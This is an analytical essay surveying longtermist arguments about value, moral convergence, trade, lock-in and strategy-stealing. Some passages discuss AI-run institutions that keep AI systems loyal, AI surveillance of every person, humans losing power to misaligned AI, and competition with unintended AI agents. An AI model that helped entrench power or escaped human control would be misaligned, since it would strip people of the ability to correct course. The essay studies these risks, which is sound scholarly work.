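Society might also treat digital minds as property when they deserve rights, or give them the vote and lose something distinctively human when they outnumber everybody else. It might fill the universe with machines that feel bliss but have no knowledge or friendships, or with knowledge and friendship when only bliss matters. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that there is often no option that would be good on most reasonable moral views, and they do not claim to know the right answers.

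This is particularly damaging to condition 3. People who run out of food know that something is wrong, but people in a common-sense utopia would have no complaint to investigate. They might even have engineered their own preferences, and their children's, so that they would be satisfied with what they had.

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest thinking of the value of the future as a product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. They compare it to the life of someone who has good friends, enough money and an interesting job, but whose severe depression may still leave that life far below the best available. If the factors are multiplied, one bad score among ten can remove nearly all the value, whereas if they were averaged, it could lower the total by at most a tenth.

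| Scores on ten factors | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|
| All at 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| Nine at 1, one at 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| All at 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| All at 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

A civilisation that scores 0.8 on each of ten factors has a future worth only 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11, even though it seems to be doing well. It would need to score about 0.99 on every factor to have a near-best future.

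In Forethought's toy model, each factor takes a random value between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future is worth about 0.03, and a future at the 75th percentile is worth about 0.034. A future at the 99.9th percentile, which represents the best feasible future, is worth about 0.48. Only about 1.5 per cent of futures are worth at least half that much.

The same arithmetic makes the repair argument much more demanding. Suppose a civilisation makes ten mistakes, each of which would reduce the value of its future by 90 per cent if nobody corrected it. Even with a 90 per cent chance of correcting each one, the expected value of its future would be only 0.91¹⁰, or about 39 per cent, of what it could have been.

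The model depends on two assumptions, that the factors multiply and that they are independent. Moorhouse and MacAskill support the first with analogies, but these are better evidence that one serious problem can spoil a great deal than that it can spoil almost everything. Someone who thinks a future full of happiness and knowledge would be worth a lot even without much diversity can reject multiplication, at least for that factor.

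Independence is easier to challenge, because the same people and institutions would work on most of the factors, and a civilisation that reasons well about one will probably reason well about others. Suppose a civilisation is equally likely to be competent, scoring 0.95 on all ten factors, or incompetent, scoring 0.65. Each factor still averages 0.8, but the competent civilisation's future is worth about 0.60 and the incompetent one's about 0.01. The average is about 0.31, nearly three times the value with every factor fixed at 0.8. Correlation between the factors can therefore greatly increase the expected value of the future without improving any factor on average. Moorhouse makes the same general point in the comments on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of the essay.

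This supports the repair argument, since competence is part of power. It helps less with factors that depend on moral judgement. A society could excel at medicine, physics and law and still be wrong about which beings matter, in which case it would probably mistreat both farm animals and digital minds.

The researcher Carl Shulman raises a different objection in the same comments. If value is the product of many factors, people who correct one will still have most of the others wrong. With a hundred factors each at 0.8, the future is worth about 0.0000000002, and perfecting one factor raises this only to about 0.00000000025. Shulman concludes that far more is at stake in worlds where wealth, better knowledge and bargaining reliably lead people to get things right. MacAskill replies that a hundred factors would make the case hopeless but five might not, and neither claims to know how many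 there are.

### Fussy and easygoing views

How hard it is to reach a mostly-great future also depends on which moral view is correct. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a view "fussy" if very few likely futures would count as mostly great on it, and "easygoing" if many would. They imagine the ways the future might go if humanity survived and people tried no harder than they do today to bring about whatever is best. A view is fussy if fewer than about 1 per cent of those futures would be mostly great on it.

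Total utilitarians, who want the largest possible sum of wellbeing, have a fussy view. Twice the resources can support twice as many happy lives, so value grows in proportion to the resources that people use well. People could reach roughly 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one part in 20 billion of the possible value. How a civilisation uses each galaxy also matters. If the best use of a galaxy produced 100 units of value and an ordinary good use produced 10, a civilisation that put every galaxy to the ordinary use would achieve a tenth of the possible value.

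Moorhouse and MacAskill think differences this large are likely. They cite a preliminary survey in which more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Both experiences came from an ordinary human brain, and future minds may be capable of much more. Intensity is not the same as value, but the survey gives some reason to doubt that most pleasant uses of resources are about equally good.

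A natural way to be less fussy is to put an upper limit on value, so that after a certain point more good things hardly improve the world. Whether this works depends on what the limit applies to. If it applies to the whole universe, which probably contains many alien civilisations, humanity can change the total only slightly. Over such a small range, even a curve that flattens out is almost straight, so in practice value still grows in proportion to humanity's resources.

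If the limit applies only to what humanity adds, and is low enough for people to approach it, the treatment of bad things becomes decisive. Let *f(x) = x/(1 + x)* be the value of *x* units of good, where one unit is a common-sense utopia around a single star. One utopia is then worth 0.5, and no number of them is worth more than 1. Now imagine a civilisation spread across all 10²² stars within reach, and let one of them be as bad as a common-sense utopia is good. If people value the goods and the bads separately, the total is

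f(10²² − 1) − f(1) ≈ 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

One terrible star system cancels half the value of all the others. If people subtract the bads from the goods before applying the limit, the total is f(10²² − 2), which is almost exactly 1, so the terrible star system hardly matters.

| Type of view | Fussy or easygoing | What a mostly-great future requires |
|---|---|---|
| No upper limit, value proportional to resources | Fussy | Nearly all reachable galaxies, put to nearly the best use |
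| Upper limit on the value of the whole universe | Fussy in practice | Much the same |
| High upper limit on what humanity adds | Fussy in practice | Much the same |
| Low upper limit, goods and bads valued separately | Fussy | Almost nothing bad anywhere |
| Low upper limit, bads subtracted from goods first | Easygoing | Perhaps one very good solar system |

Moorhouse and MacAskill think the easygoing view also has strange implications. On this view, a million galaxies of good things exactly balanced by a million galaxies of horrors are worth 0. Adding one common-sense utopia around one star would raise the value to 0.5, the same as if that utopia were all that existed, even though the horrors would remain. If the view also has no lower limit on value, or a very low one, a small chance of a terrible future can outweigh a large chance of a wonderful one, and people who hold it may have to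 welcome extinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that most plausible views are fussy.

The alternatives are not obviously better. In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), a written debate hosted by Toby Tremlett, MacAskill himself gives the best reason to be easygoing. If value grows in proportion to resources, then a one-in-10²² chance of an ideal society around every star, with extinction otherwise, is about as good as a guaranteed utopia around one star. He calls this the most serious problem for classical utilitarianism. He would also be reluctant to swap a guaranteed utopia for a 10 per cent chance of one twenty times the size. Another participant, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen, adds that value must have an upper limit if the usual axioms of rational choice are extended in the most natural way to gambles with infinitely many outcomes.

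Lukas Gloor defends common-sense utopia in the same debate because it would give people alive today most of what they want for themselves and those they love. He doubts that the interests of possible future people should simply outweigh this. Michael St Jules objects to views on which each extra individual matters less than the one before, because he worries that they lead people to favour those whose moral standing is most certain, starting with themselves.

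These arguments leave easygoing views with a reasonable chance of being right, but it is hard to decide what to do with that chance. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe someone who divides her confidence equally between three views, on which a common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001, 0.8 and 0.8. The simple average is about 0.53, which makes the utopia a mostly-great future. But taking this average assumes that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future is equally large on all three views. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the gap is larger on the first view, which sets no upper limit on value. That view would then count for more and make the average fussier. They admit that such comparisons are too difficult to support strong conclusions.

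If an easygoing view is right, people could leave many mistakes uncorrected and still have a mostly-great future, so the repair argument has to show much less. Moorhouse points out in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* that even on a fussy view, a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible one could be wildly better than the present, and that all the joy and discovery in it would be real.

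### Human values and other values

The idea that losing one thing can ruin everything is older than these essays. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that a future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by goals that reliably inherit the details of human morals. Those goals must also inherit what he calls metamorals, the standards by which people judge and revise their morals. He was thinking of AI systems that come to control the future. According to a later summary of the essay, if someone built such a system with nearly all human values but left out one, the future could turn out dull, pointless or empty.

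Yudkowsky argues that most possible goals would not lead to anything we could recognise as valuable, even after we set our prejudices aside. He is answering an imagined opponent who would be happy for a galaxy of very different beings to pursue their own goals and thinks it bigoted to insist on human ones.

His claim is compatible with the repair argument. If inheriting human morals and metamorals is what protects the future, then people who keep their power have what matters most, including the standards they need to correct their mistakes. The reason to fear AI takeover would be that it gives power to something without those standards. Moorhouse and MacAskill, by contrast, argue that most of the value could be lost even while humans remain in charge and everyone is satisfied.

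If a small error in an AI system's goals would be ruinous, then small differences between two people's values might be too, once each of them could reshape galaxies. Human values may have seemed similar enough so far because nobody has had the power to pursue any of them to an extreme. But we can't infer much from either claim about a future in which people use their power moderately and keep revising what they do with it.

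### Would people come to agree?

People may hit a narrow target if they aim at it. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, but aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them. So in *Convergence and Compromise* Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether people would find the right values and act on them. In the most hopeful possibility, which they call WAM-convergence, most people with power end up with the same moral view (*widespread*), that view is correct (*accurate*), and they care enough to act on it (*motivational*).

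Moorhouse and MacAskill think a mostly-great future needs people who want to do whatever is best, since nobody yet knows what the best future looks like. Such people will change course if they learn that something else would do more good, while somebody who helps the poor because she cares about the poor will carry on.

People with very different outlooks nearly all favour health, wealth and freedom, as an optimist could point out. They can agree on these goods without agreeing on what they are for, because the goods, like power, are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who values pleasure and someone who values the satisfaction of preferences will both build hospitals. When they have cured every disease, the first may want to create minds in a state of undifferentiated bliss, and the second may think those minds have hardly any preferences to satisfy.

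People also have reasons to conform. In 1890 the president of the Mormon Church, under heavy pressure from the United States government, announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. But people who come to agree because of pressure may stop agreeing when the pressure ends.

People have not yet reflected very much, so their moral views may be close together only because they have had little time to diverge. If moral views wandered at random, the expected distance between two people's views would grow with the square root of the time spent reflecting. A hundred times as much reflection would then leave them, on average, ten times as far apart.

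But this comparison assumes what it needs to prove, because walkers who are all looking for the same spring will spread out at first and then come together. Much moral disagreement depends on factual questions, such as what would happen if a country legalised euthanasia, and better knowledge should settle many of these questions. Advanced AI systems could also point out errors in people's reasoning and help each person explore where years of careful thought would lead. Societies have already moved closer together on some questions, and in the World Values Survey, people tend to put more weight on self-expression as their countries grow richer.

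Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that all of this has some force. But they think the spread of liberal values may have been an accident of who industrialised first and who won the major wars. They think it may also have been an effect of an economy that depends on educated workers, which may not last if machines do most of the work. The trend is also not uniform. Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev reported in 2024 that the gap between Western countries and the rest of the world on subjects such as divorce and homosexuality had widened over forty years.

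Better reasoning would also not help people who ignored its results. Someone choosing a birthday present for a partner may suspect that after a thousand years of moral reflection he would give the money to strangers instead, but he will probably still buy the present. Politicians similarly tend to choose advisers who share their outlook and can help them act on it.

Wealth may not make people generous enough to change this. In theory it should, because a person's own needs are easier to satisfy than the desire to do good, so a rich enough person with even a slight wish to help others would spend most of their money doing so. Billionaires are a partial test. They give away about 50 billion dollars a year, which is about 6 per cent of the 800 billion that their 16 trillion or so would yield at a 5 per cent return. They may give more when they are richer or older, but the evidence so far is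 discouraging for Christiano's hope that altruists will shape the far future.

Moorhouse and MacAskill's main argument is a dilemma about whether moral realism is true. If it is, there are moral facts independent of what anybody thinks, but those facts may be as strange to us as quantum mechanics was to physicists. People might learn them and not care, or might prefer not to learn them. If realism is false, there are no such facts to lead everybody to the same moral views. Two utilitarians would still have to agree on exactly which experiences are best and which kinds of brain produce them most efficiently. On a fussy view, even a slight disagreement would leave each of them without most of what they wanted.

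Moorhouse and MacAskill think that, after enough reflection, either almost all beings would probably converge on the same values or hardly any would. They consider this more likely than the popular middle position, that humans would agree with each other while aliens and AI systems would disagree with them. They think a shared human nature is too vague to lead everyone to the same narrow target. If anything can, it is probably something that would also persuade aliens, such as the strength of the arguments or the nature of good experiences.

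On an easygoing view, people would need to agree about much less. Convergence therefore seems most likely to fail where the repair argument most depends on it.

### Trade without agreement

People can also get what they want from others who don't share their values. A collector who wants every Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar can pay the owners more than the coins are worth to them, without convincing anybody else that the coins matter. The philosopher Toby Ord calls the equivalent in ethics "moral trade". Somebody who cares about farm animals could pay a shop to sell plant-based food more cheaply, and its customers would eat fewer animals without changing their values.

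This would make condition 3 much easier to satisfy, because the people who see a mistake would not need to be a majority as long as they had something to offer the rest. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider cases in which as few as one person in a million (about 8,000 people today) holds the correct view and wants to act on it.

In their most hopeful example, most people want a common-sense utopia and a minority are total utilitarians. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave every other galaxy to the minority, which would give both groups nearly everything they could want. Groups with different tastes might also share the same resources. If some people value only bliss and others value mainly wisdom, they could create beings who are both blissful and wise.

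Trade works less well between groups that all want as many resources as possible. Two sects that want to fill the universe with temples to different gods have little to offer each other, though either could make a deal with an environmentalist. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that people with altruistic values might be about ten times as common among those whose desires keep growing with their resources as in the population as a whole. If one person in 1,000 were an altruist, altruists would make up about 1 per cent of that group. If they had no useful trades to make and held resources in proportion to their numbers, they could secure only about 1 per cent of the value available on their view.

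Threats are a more serious problem. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, Alice can threaten to mistreat a great many of them unless Bob gives her some of his resources. Because Bob cares, he loses whether or not he gives in. Threats therefore work best against people who recognise suffering, and these people may be the least willing to make them.

Even a few threats, if carried out, could do enormous damage. Suppose people spend 99 per cent of resources on good things and 1 per cent on carrying out threats. If a unit of bad cancels a unit of good, the total value is 0.99 − 0.01, or 0.98. If bads count a hundred times as much as goods, the total is 0.99 − 1, or −0.01, which is slightly worse than nothing. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that when such threats are common enough to matter, trade makes a mostly-great future likely only on easygoing views that do not give bads much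 extra weight. If people could prevent the threats, trade would probably be enough on most views except those on which value grows in proportion to resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill are unsure whether any legal system could reliably prevent such threats, and say they have not studied the question in depth.

Trade can fail for other reasons. If only a few people hold power, there may be nobody among them with the correct view, and the people who do have it will have nothing to bargain with. A majority could ban something that a minority values highly, as most rich countries ban psychedelic drugs. Or an early decision could become permanent before people had finished reflecting, so that those who later saw the mistake would have no one left to trade with.

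When he wrote *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill thought that the expected value of the future, if humanity survived, was less than 1 per cent of what it could be. Some of the arguments about convergence and trade later raised his estimate to nearly 10 per cent, and further analysis lowered it to between 5 and 10 per cent. These are one philosopher's judgements, and someone more confident in an easygoing view would choose a much higher number. They are also averages over very different futures, so an estimate of 10 per cent could mean that nearly every future is mediocre, or that about one in ten is superb and the rest are worth very little.

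## Can a mistake become permanent although people still hold power?

Suppose the people of the silent civilisation come to regret the loss of music and have enough money to bring it back. Condition 4 of the repair argument requires that nothing stops them. But an earlier government might have banned music and left enforcement to machines that nobody can now switch off, which would require a great deal of control over the future. Rivals that spend everything on growth could also stop them if nobody has enough control to prevent ruinous competition, because any city that paid for an orchestra would soon lose its land to a city that didn't.

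### Settling the future early

William MacAskill's essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) is about effects that are path-dependent, meaning they could easily not have happened if history had gone differently. The effects are also extremely persistent, so we should expect them to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime. Finally, they are predictable, meaning that knowing about them should change our estimate of how good even the very distant future will be.

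A permanent ban on music would have all three properties. If music merely went out of fashion and returned within a century, the loss would not be persistent. The death of the sun will be persistent, but it will happen whatever people do. A traffic jam that changes which couples meet may change who is alive a million years from now, but nobody can tell whether that change is for the better.

MacAskill prefers this idea to "lock-in" because that term suggests a state that nobody can leave. Some of the cases that worry him most involve rulers who could change their society at any time but never want to. He also sees problems with defining lock-in as any state that is likely to persist. For example, a society might be stuck in an endless cycle of booms and busts even though its condition keeps changing.

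Rulers who never want to change their society make conditions 3 and 4 hard to tell apart. If a dictator could bring music back but sees nothing wrong with its absence, condition 3 fails, because the person with power does not recognise the mistake. His subjects may recognise it, but he prevents them from correcting it. Condition 4 fails by itself only if the dictator changes his mind but can no longer undo his own arrangements.

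Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman define lock-in differently in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). A feature of the future becomes locked in when how it will turn out is notably uncertain before some moment and much less uncertain afterwards. If music had a 50 per cent chance of surviving in the long run before a new constitution and a 1 per cent chance after it, the constitution locked in the absence of music, even if it can still be repealed. Human extinction also counts as lock-in under this definition.

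They admit that their definition does not distinguish a rash decision from a careful one. A society that has thought about its values for centuries, and would still listen to a new argument, may be as predictable as one whose founders forbade all argument. This matters for the repair argument because the careful society could still correct a mistake if somebody pointed it out.

### What has kept values changing

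Values have changed throughout history partly because people die, cannot choose what their children will believe, and lose power to inventors, rebels and foreign armies. MacAskill thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI) could weaken all of these causes. AGI here means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person.

A ruler who lived for a very long time would not need a successor. MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s copying his mind into a computer, or training an AI system to imitate him closely. Stalin could then live indefinitely and fill the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Medical advances might also let biological rulers live for a very long time.

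People who did die could choose their successors' values, as Christiano also suggests, especially if most future minds are AI systems that somebody has to design. A dictator who had designed his subjects to approve of him would not need to spy on them. A free society could also stop making moral progress if each generation could make the next one agree with it. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them, and moral progress may work similarly.

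People might also choose their own beliefs and make them impossible to change. A religious zealot could remove his capacity for doubt, and a party member could prove her loyalty by making it permanent. Ordinary people might come under pressure to do the same with whatever views their neighbours consider decent. Someone could even choose both to obey a particular teacher and to keep wanting to obey him, and would then not want to undo the choice.

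Inventions would disrupt society less often if people had already made nearly all the important ones, a condition known as technological maturity. Better forecasting would help rulers avoid blunders and prepare for floods and diseases. Foreign rivals would matter less if one country or alliance dominated the world, or if defence became so much easier than attack that each power could keep what it had. If star systems are easy to defend, whoever claims them first might keep them for as long as they last. If they were auctioned instead, whoever was richest at the time would get the same advantage.

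A government would not need all of these technologies at the start. It could use a short period of secure power to gain a longer one, which MacAskill calls reaching "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose a government's first term is ten years, and it uses each term to secure another twice as long. If its risk of losing power is 10 per cent in every term, its chance of completing ten terms, or more than 10,000 years, is about 35 per cent, and it will almost certainly fall eventually. If the risk starts at 10 per cent but halves with each term, its chance of lasting forever is about 81 per cent. The government therefore needs to reduce its risk quickly as well as extend its rule.

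MacAskill thinks this could begin soon. In Forethought's summary, *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he estimates a more than one-in-three chance that an intelligence explosion, a period of extremely rapid AI-driven progress, will start within ten years. He expects it to favour whichever country is slightly ahead, and to give that country's leaders an urgent reason to secure their position against new weapons and persuasive new ideologies. These are his personal judgements, and much of the argument is less urgent for anyone who expects slower progress.

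### An institution that could last

Rulers who want their values to outlast them need an institution that preserves those values, acts on them and survives its enemies. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI would make it feasible to maintain such an institution for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions, but they say much less about whether anyone would build one.

Written instructions preserve only part of what their writers thought. We cannot ask the people who wrote the Bible about technologies they never imagined. A future institution could instead store a whole mind, either a copied human brain or an AI system that had discussed the founders' values with them at length, and consult it whenever a new case arose.

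Digital storage can preserve such a mind almost perfectly. If each copy of a digit has an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the majority of three copies is wrong about 0.03 per cent of the time, and the majority of five about 0.001 per cent. Computers can repeat calculations in the same way, and the extra hardware needed grows only slowly with the length of the calculation. A meteor strike would destroy every copy in one building, so the institution would keep others elsewhere and replace any it lost.

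It would be harder to make sure that AI systems act on the stored values. The systems would have to keep learning about the world, and what they learned might change what they wanted. Finnveden and colleagues suggest several precautions:

- For an important decision, the institution starts up fresh copies of the original mind, briefs them in different ways and lets them compare their conclusions.
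- Systems that do routine jobs return often to a version that others have thoroughly tested.
- Systems that need long experience work under supervisors that have learned less and changed less.
- If an argument keeps changing the systems' values, the institution keeps them away from it.

An institution that prevents philosophical reflection to keep its values stable could lose the only likely way to correct a mistake in them. Finnveden and colleagues point out that even an incoherent set of values might stay stable if the institution prevented all progress in philosophy. They also allow that all institutions willing to reflect might eventually reach similar conclusions. In that case, only institutions that refused to reflect could preserve a wide variety of values, and those values might be the ones most in need of correction.

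The institution would also have to prevent a revolution. Human dictators depend on soldiers and officials who may desert them, but the institution could use loyal AI systems for every essential job. It could even assign an AI system to watch each person. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent chips that could probably match the computing speed of a human brain. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would have cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the world's output. But the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 each decade. If it fell tenfold in each of the next three decades, watching everyone would cost about $700 billion a year.

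Finnveden and colleagues are more confident about storing values and preventing disruption than about making AI systems loyal and keeping them loyal. They wrote in 2023 that nobody had solved the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. A dominant institution would have an easier version of the problem, because human-level systems would be enough and it could spend years testing them without worrying about competitors. If people never solve even this version, they are more likely to lose power to AI systems than to keep their present freedom to change course. Losing power in this way would mean that condition 2 fails, rather than condition 4.

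The argument also assumes that the institution starts with uncontested economic and military power and wants to keep it. Finnveden and colleagues are unsure about cybersecurity, since one successful attack might do more damage in a highly centralised world. Over billions of years, more powerful aliens might also arrive. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, with 20 per cent as their lower bound. They are much more confident that a society on Earth could stay stable for millions of years, because it could do so by refusing to change at all.

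### Failed attempts and fading effects

Attempts to rule forever have a poor record. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years. Mary I of England burned Protestants and ordered everyone to attend Mass, but within a few years Elizabeth I had outlawed the Mass. Japan had almost eliminated guns during its isolation, but rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. On this evidence, a sceptic can reasonably expect the next attempt to fail too.

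Finnveden and colleagues reply that most of these attempts failed for reasons that might not apply to an institution run by AI systems. Germany lost to foreign armies, for example, and a world government would have no foreign enemies. Their reply is stronger for some causes of failure than for others. They cite Anders Sandberg's analysis, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if nobody aged. So a very long life would do little for a dictator who still had to worry about coups.

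Destroying a set of values has sometimes been easier than preserving one. MacAskill describes Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, which began in 1209 and killed about 200,000 of them. By 1350 Catharism had disappeared from Europe. But the Church failed to keep Europe Catholic, and Protestantism later spread with the help of the printing press. So although most regimes meant to be permanent fail, the losses they cause may still be permanent.

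A broader objection is that the effects of present actions will "wash out" over very long periods, as many later events push the future in other directions. In *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, Schwitzgebel claims that nobody can justifiably believe that anything we can do now will have a non-negligible positive influence a billion or more years from now. He argues that every action has some chance of producing infinitely many good and bad effects, which would swamp any finite effect in the calculation. He also argues that we have no idea which actions are more likely to turn out well over such periods, and he applies this even to nuclear war and human extinction.

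MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably before settling in one slot. Past upheavals do not show that upheaval will continue if its causes are about to disappear. He also denies that someone can accept the wash-out objection in general but make an exception for extinction. If humans died out, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation on Earth, provided most other mammals survived. He puts the chance that aliens would otherwise settle our part of the universe at around 50 per cent. If both chances were 50 per cent and independent, there would be only a one in four chance that our region stayed empty. Showing that preventing extinction matters as much as people usually suppose would require comparing human civilisation with its replacements, which the sceptic claims nobody can do.

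This reply works against people who make an exception for extinction, but Schwitzgebel makes none. His argument, though, is about what we can predict, while condition 4 is about what will happen. If he is right, people may have no way to guard against permanent mistakes, but a mistake could become permanent even if nobody alive today could have known which decision would cause it. He would also deny that we can know that human power makes the distant future better, which the repair argument is meant to show.

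The philosopher David Thorstad takes a milder position in *The scope of longtermism*. He accepts that a philanthropist who is free to support any cause may do well to choose one aimed at the distant future, but he doubts that long-term effects matter most in many other decisions. His view is compatible with a few decisions having permanent effects, such as how to design the first institutions that AI systems will enforce.

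### Keeping a share of the future

A reader of MacAskill's summary asks what would happen if several immortal rulers or AI institutions had conflicting values and fought each other. The reader suspects that natural selection would determine the outcome. If so, no single founder would determine it, and people could become unable to correct a mistake without losing to their rivals.

Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, considers a world that people share with AI systems whose goals nobody intended. He assumes that whatever strategy such a system uses to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources can use an equivalent one. They would seek *flexible* influence, which is useful for many goals, and could later use it for whatever they decide is best. If this holds, people who control 99 per cent of resources at the start should end with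 about 99 per cent of the influence.

This is based on a mathematical argument in Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. In a unit-sum game, the players divide a fixed total of 1, so one player's gain is always a loss for others. Taylor proves a result for symmetric games, where swapping the players changes nothing. For any whole number k above 1, a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players can secure at least (k − 1)/k of the total on average, if it knows the other players' strategy.

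Suppose 99 of 100 players form a coalition and the other is a rival. Each coalition member independently chooses actions with the same probabilities as the rival. By symmetry, every player has the same expected share. The shares add up to 1, so the rival expects 1/100 and the coalition 99/100. The coalition does not need to understand the game, because the strategy it copies already reflects whatever the rival knows.

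The result is weaker for smaller majorities. A commenter on Taylor's post notes that a coalition with just under two-thirds of the players may be unable to secure more than half of the total. Taylor also shows that in some games a majority can do much better than its size suggests. In one such game, each player picks a number from 1 to 1,000 and the prize goes to everyone who picked the most popular number. A majority that secretly agrees on a random number will win nearly everything, since each outsider has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing it. Minorities have no comparable guarantee, so people who start with 10 per cent of resources cannot rely on her theorem.

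Taylor acknowledges that copying is harder in reality, because the best way to gain resources depends on circumstances. A country with no coast cannot copy its rival's navy, so it would have to work out what the rival would do if it had no coast either.

Even if the assumption holds, it only preserves the shares people start with. Christiano's earlier essay *machine intelligence and capital* suggests that the arrival of machine intelligence may lead to "a substantial crystallization of influence", with long-lasting consequences. If 1 per cent of the silent civilisation's people love music when this happens, they might keep 1 per cent of its resources forever, which would be plenty for a few thousand orchestras. But if the correct moral view is fussy and 1 per cent of people hold it, they could be unable to achieve most of the value unless they found good trades.

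### When copying fails

Christiano lists eleven ways in which the assumption might fail, and most of them belong to one of three types.

Some goals are easier to pursue than others. It is easier to check whether an AI system has raised a company's profits than whether it has made anyone wiser, so it may be easier to build AI systems and institutions that pursue profit. Large groups can also unite more easily behind simple goals.

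People have needs that AI systems lack. People have to stay alive, which makes them vulnerable to pandemics and food shortages. They also have to stay in contact with the world, which exposes them to manipulation. And they want many things besides influence, such as immediate comfort.

The world is also not a unit-sum game. A group that is willing to destroy things can use threats, and a group that wants others to have less may be pleased when everyone loses. Small groups can also leave shared problems for large ones to solve. If two groups each have 50 units of resources and only one spends 10 of them on preventing pandemics, both are safer, but the group that spent them has only 44 per cent of what remains.

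In the discussion that followed, Christiano added that even if researchers know how to build AI systems that serve people faithfully, some people may hand their resources to other systems because it seems like a good idea at the time.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist, objects that people will make mistakes that a ruthless AI system would not. An AI assistant that respects its owner's wishes may have to respect these mistakes too, and people cannot copy a strategy that is too subtle for them to understand. Christiano answers that the assistant should do what its owner would want on reflection, such as gaining flexible influence while leaving the owner in control. Dai finds this idea of people's preferences too vague for the argument to depend on it so heavily. Christiano's reply does seem to require AI systems that know better than people do what those people would want.

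They also disagree about people who care mostly about the near future. Christiano thinks that such people have less influence over the long run, which gives unintended AI systems a one-time advantage. Dai replies that even a one-time advantage could mean losing much of the value of the universe. If people have half of all resources and invest a tenth of their share in the distant future, while AI systems invest all of theirs, people account for only about 9 per cent of the total investment. If people started with 99 per cent of resources, they would account for about 91 per cent.

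Dai also built a small game to show how caution can be a disadvantage. Two groups, A and B, compete for control. A values winning at 3, a win for B at 2 and a disaster, in which both lose, at 0. B values winning at 3 and everything else at 0. A moves first and can surrender, pass, or press a button that gives it a 60 per cent chance of winning and a 40 per cent chance of causing a disaster. If A passes, B has the same options with the same odds. If both pass, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning.

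B would press the button, because pressing is worth 0.6 × 3, or 1.8, and passing is worth only 1.5. A can foresee this, so passing is worth 0.6 × 2, or 1.2, to A. Pressing is worth 1.8 to A and surrendering is worth 2, so A surrenders at once. The two groups have the same moves and odds, but B wins everything because A cares what happens if it loses.

### How much competitors would waste

Defenders of strategy-stealing reply that once AI systems reliably do what their owners want, the contest is nearly unit-sum for people who care mostly about the very long run. Such people mainly want resources in space, the supply of which is roughly fixed. Dai doubts that the supply is fixed, because rivals might use up resources in a race to claim more.

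He illustrates this with two players who each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. If they spend amounts a and b of what they own on the race, the first player ends up with

0.5 − a + a/(a + b).

When both players spend 0.25, neither can do better by changing only their own spending. They then divide the second galaxy equally, as they would have if each had spent the same tiny amount, but together they have burned a quarter of everything the two galaxies contained.

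Whether real competitors would waste this much depends on what they gain by using more resources. A probe travelling a billion light years at 99.99 per cent of the speed of light arrives about 900,000 years before one travelling at 99.9 per cent, and needs about three times as much energy. Tripling the energy again raises the speed to 99.999 per cent but gains only another 90,000 years. A small lead could still be worth having if whoever arrives first keeps the galaxy. But MacAskill estimates that the sun produces enough energy in minutes or hours to send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to all the galaxies beyond it. If he is right, competitors could race about as fast as physics allows and still have nearly all their resources left. Dai responds that they might use the rest to build more ships, and warships to escort them.

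The reply seems reasonable for the race itself, but it does not address Dai's game, in which the careful group loses before anyone has burned anything. It also assumes that all the competitors want resources for some later purpose.

### Values that win by consuming

In his 2025 talk *Can Goodness Compete?*, Joseph Carlsmith questions that assumption. He expects machines will eventually do almost every job better than people, but this alone would not defeat human values, since the machines could work for people who hold those values. He asks whether some values would lose even if everyone had equally capable and obedient machines.

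Carlsmith separates two problems that he thinks people often confuse. One is the negative-sum contest, such as an arms race, in which everybody ends up worse off than they needed to be. All of them would therefore welcome an enforceable agreement, and better technology may make such agreements easier. Dai's two players could agree to divide the second galaxy and keep the resources they would otherwise have burned.

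An agreement of this kind is impossible with what Carlsmith calls "locusts", agents that want to consume resources as fast as possible for its own sake. Suppose that burning an entire galaxy would let a civilisation reach the next one 1 per cent faster. Locusts would burn it, but somebody who wanted to fill the galaxy with music or paperclips would refuse. People who copied the locusts' strategy could win only by destroying the resources they were competing for.

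Carlsmith also gives less extreme examples. An agent that refuses to lie or exploit others may lose to one that is willing to, and an agent that stops to reflect may lose to one that never does. Someone who does not mind if their values change can also avoid the effort of preserving them. Liberal societies have competed well for about a century, but he thinks this is a small sample of the political systems that might be possible.

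Carlsmith's argument is easier to make because he can choose the competitor. He concedes to a questioner that it would be very surprising if no possible set of values had an advantage over good ones. For locusts to be a practical danger, somebody has to create them, or competition has to push ordinary agents towards becoming like them. Carlsmith thinks competition could plausibly do this, because agents that come to value growth for its own sake may gain an advantage over those that value it only as a means.

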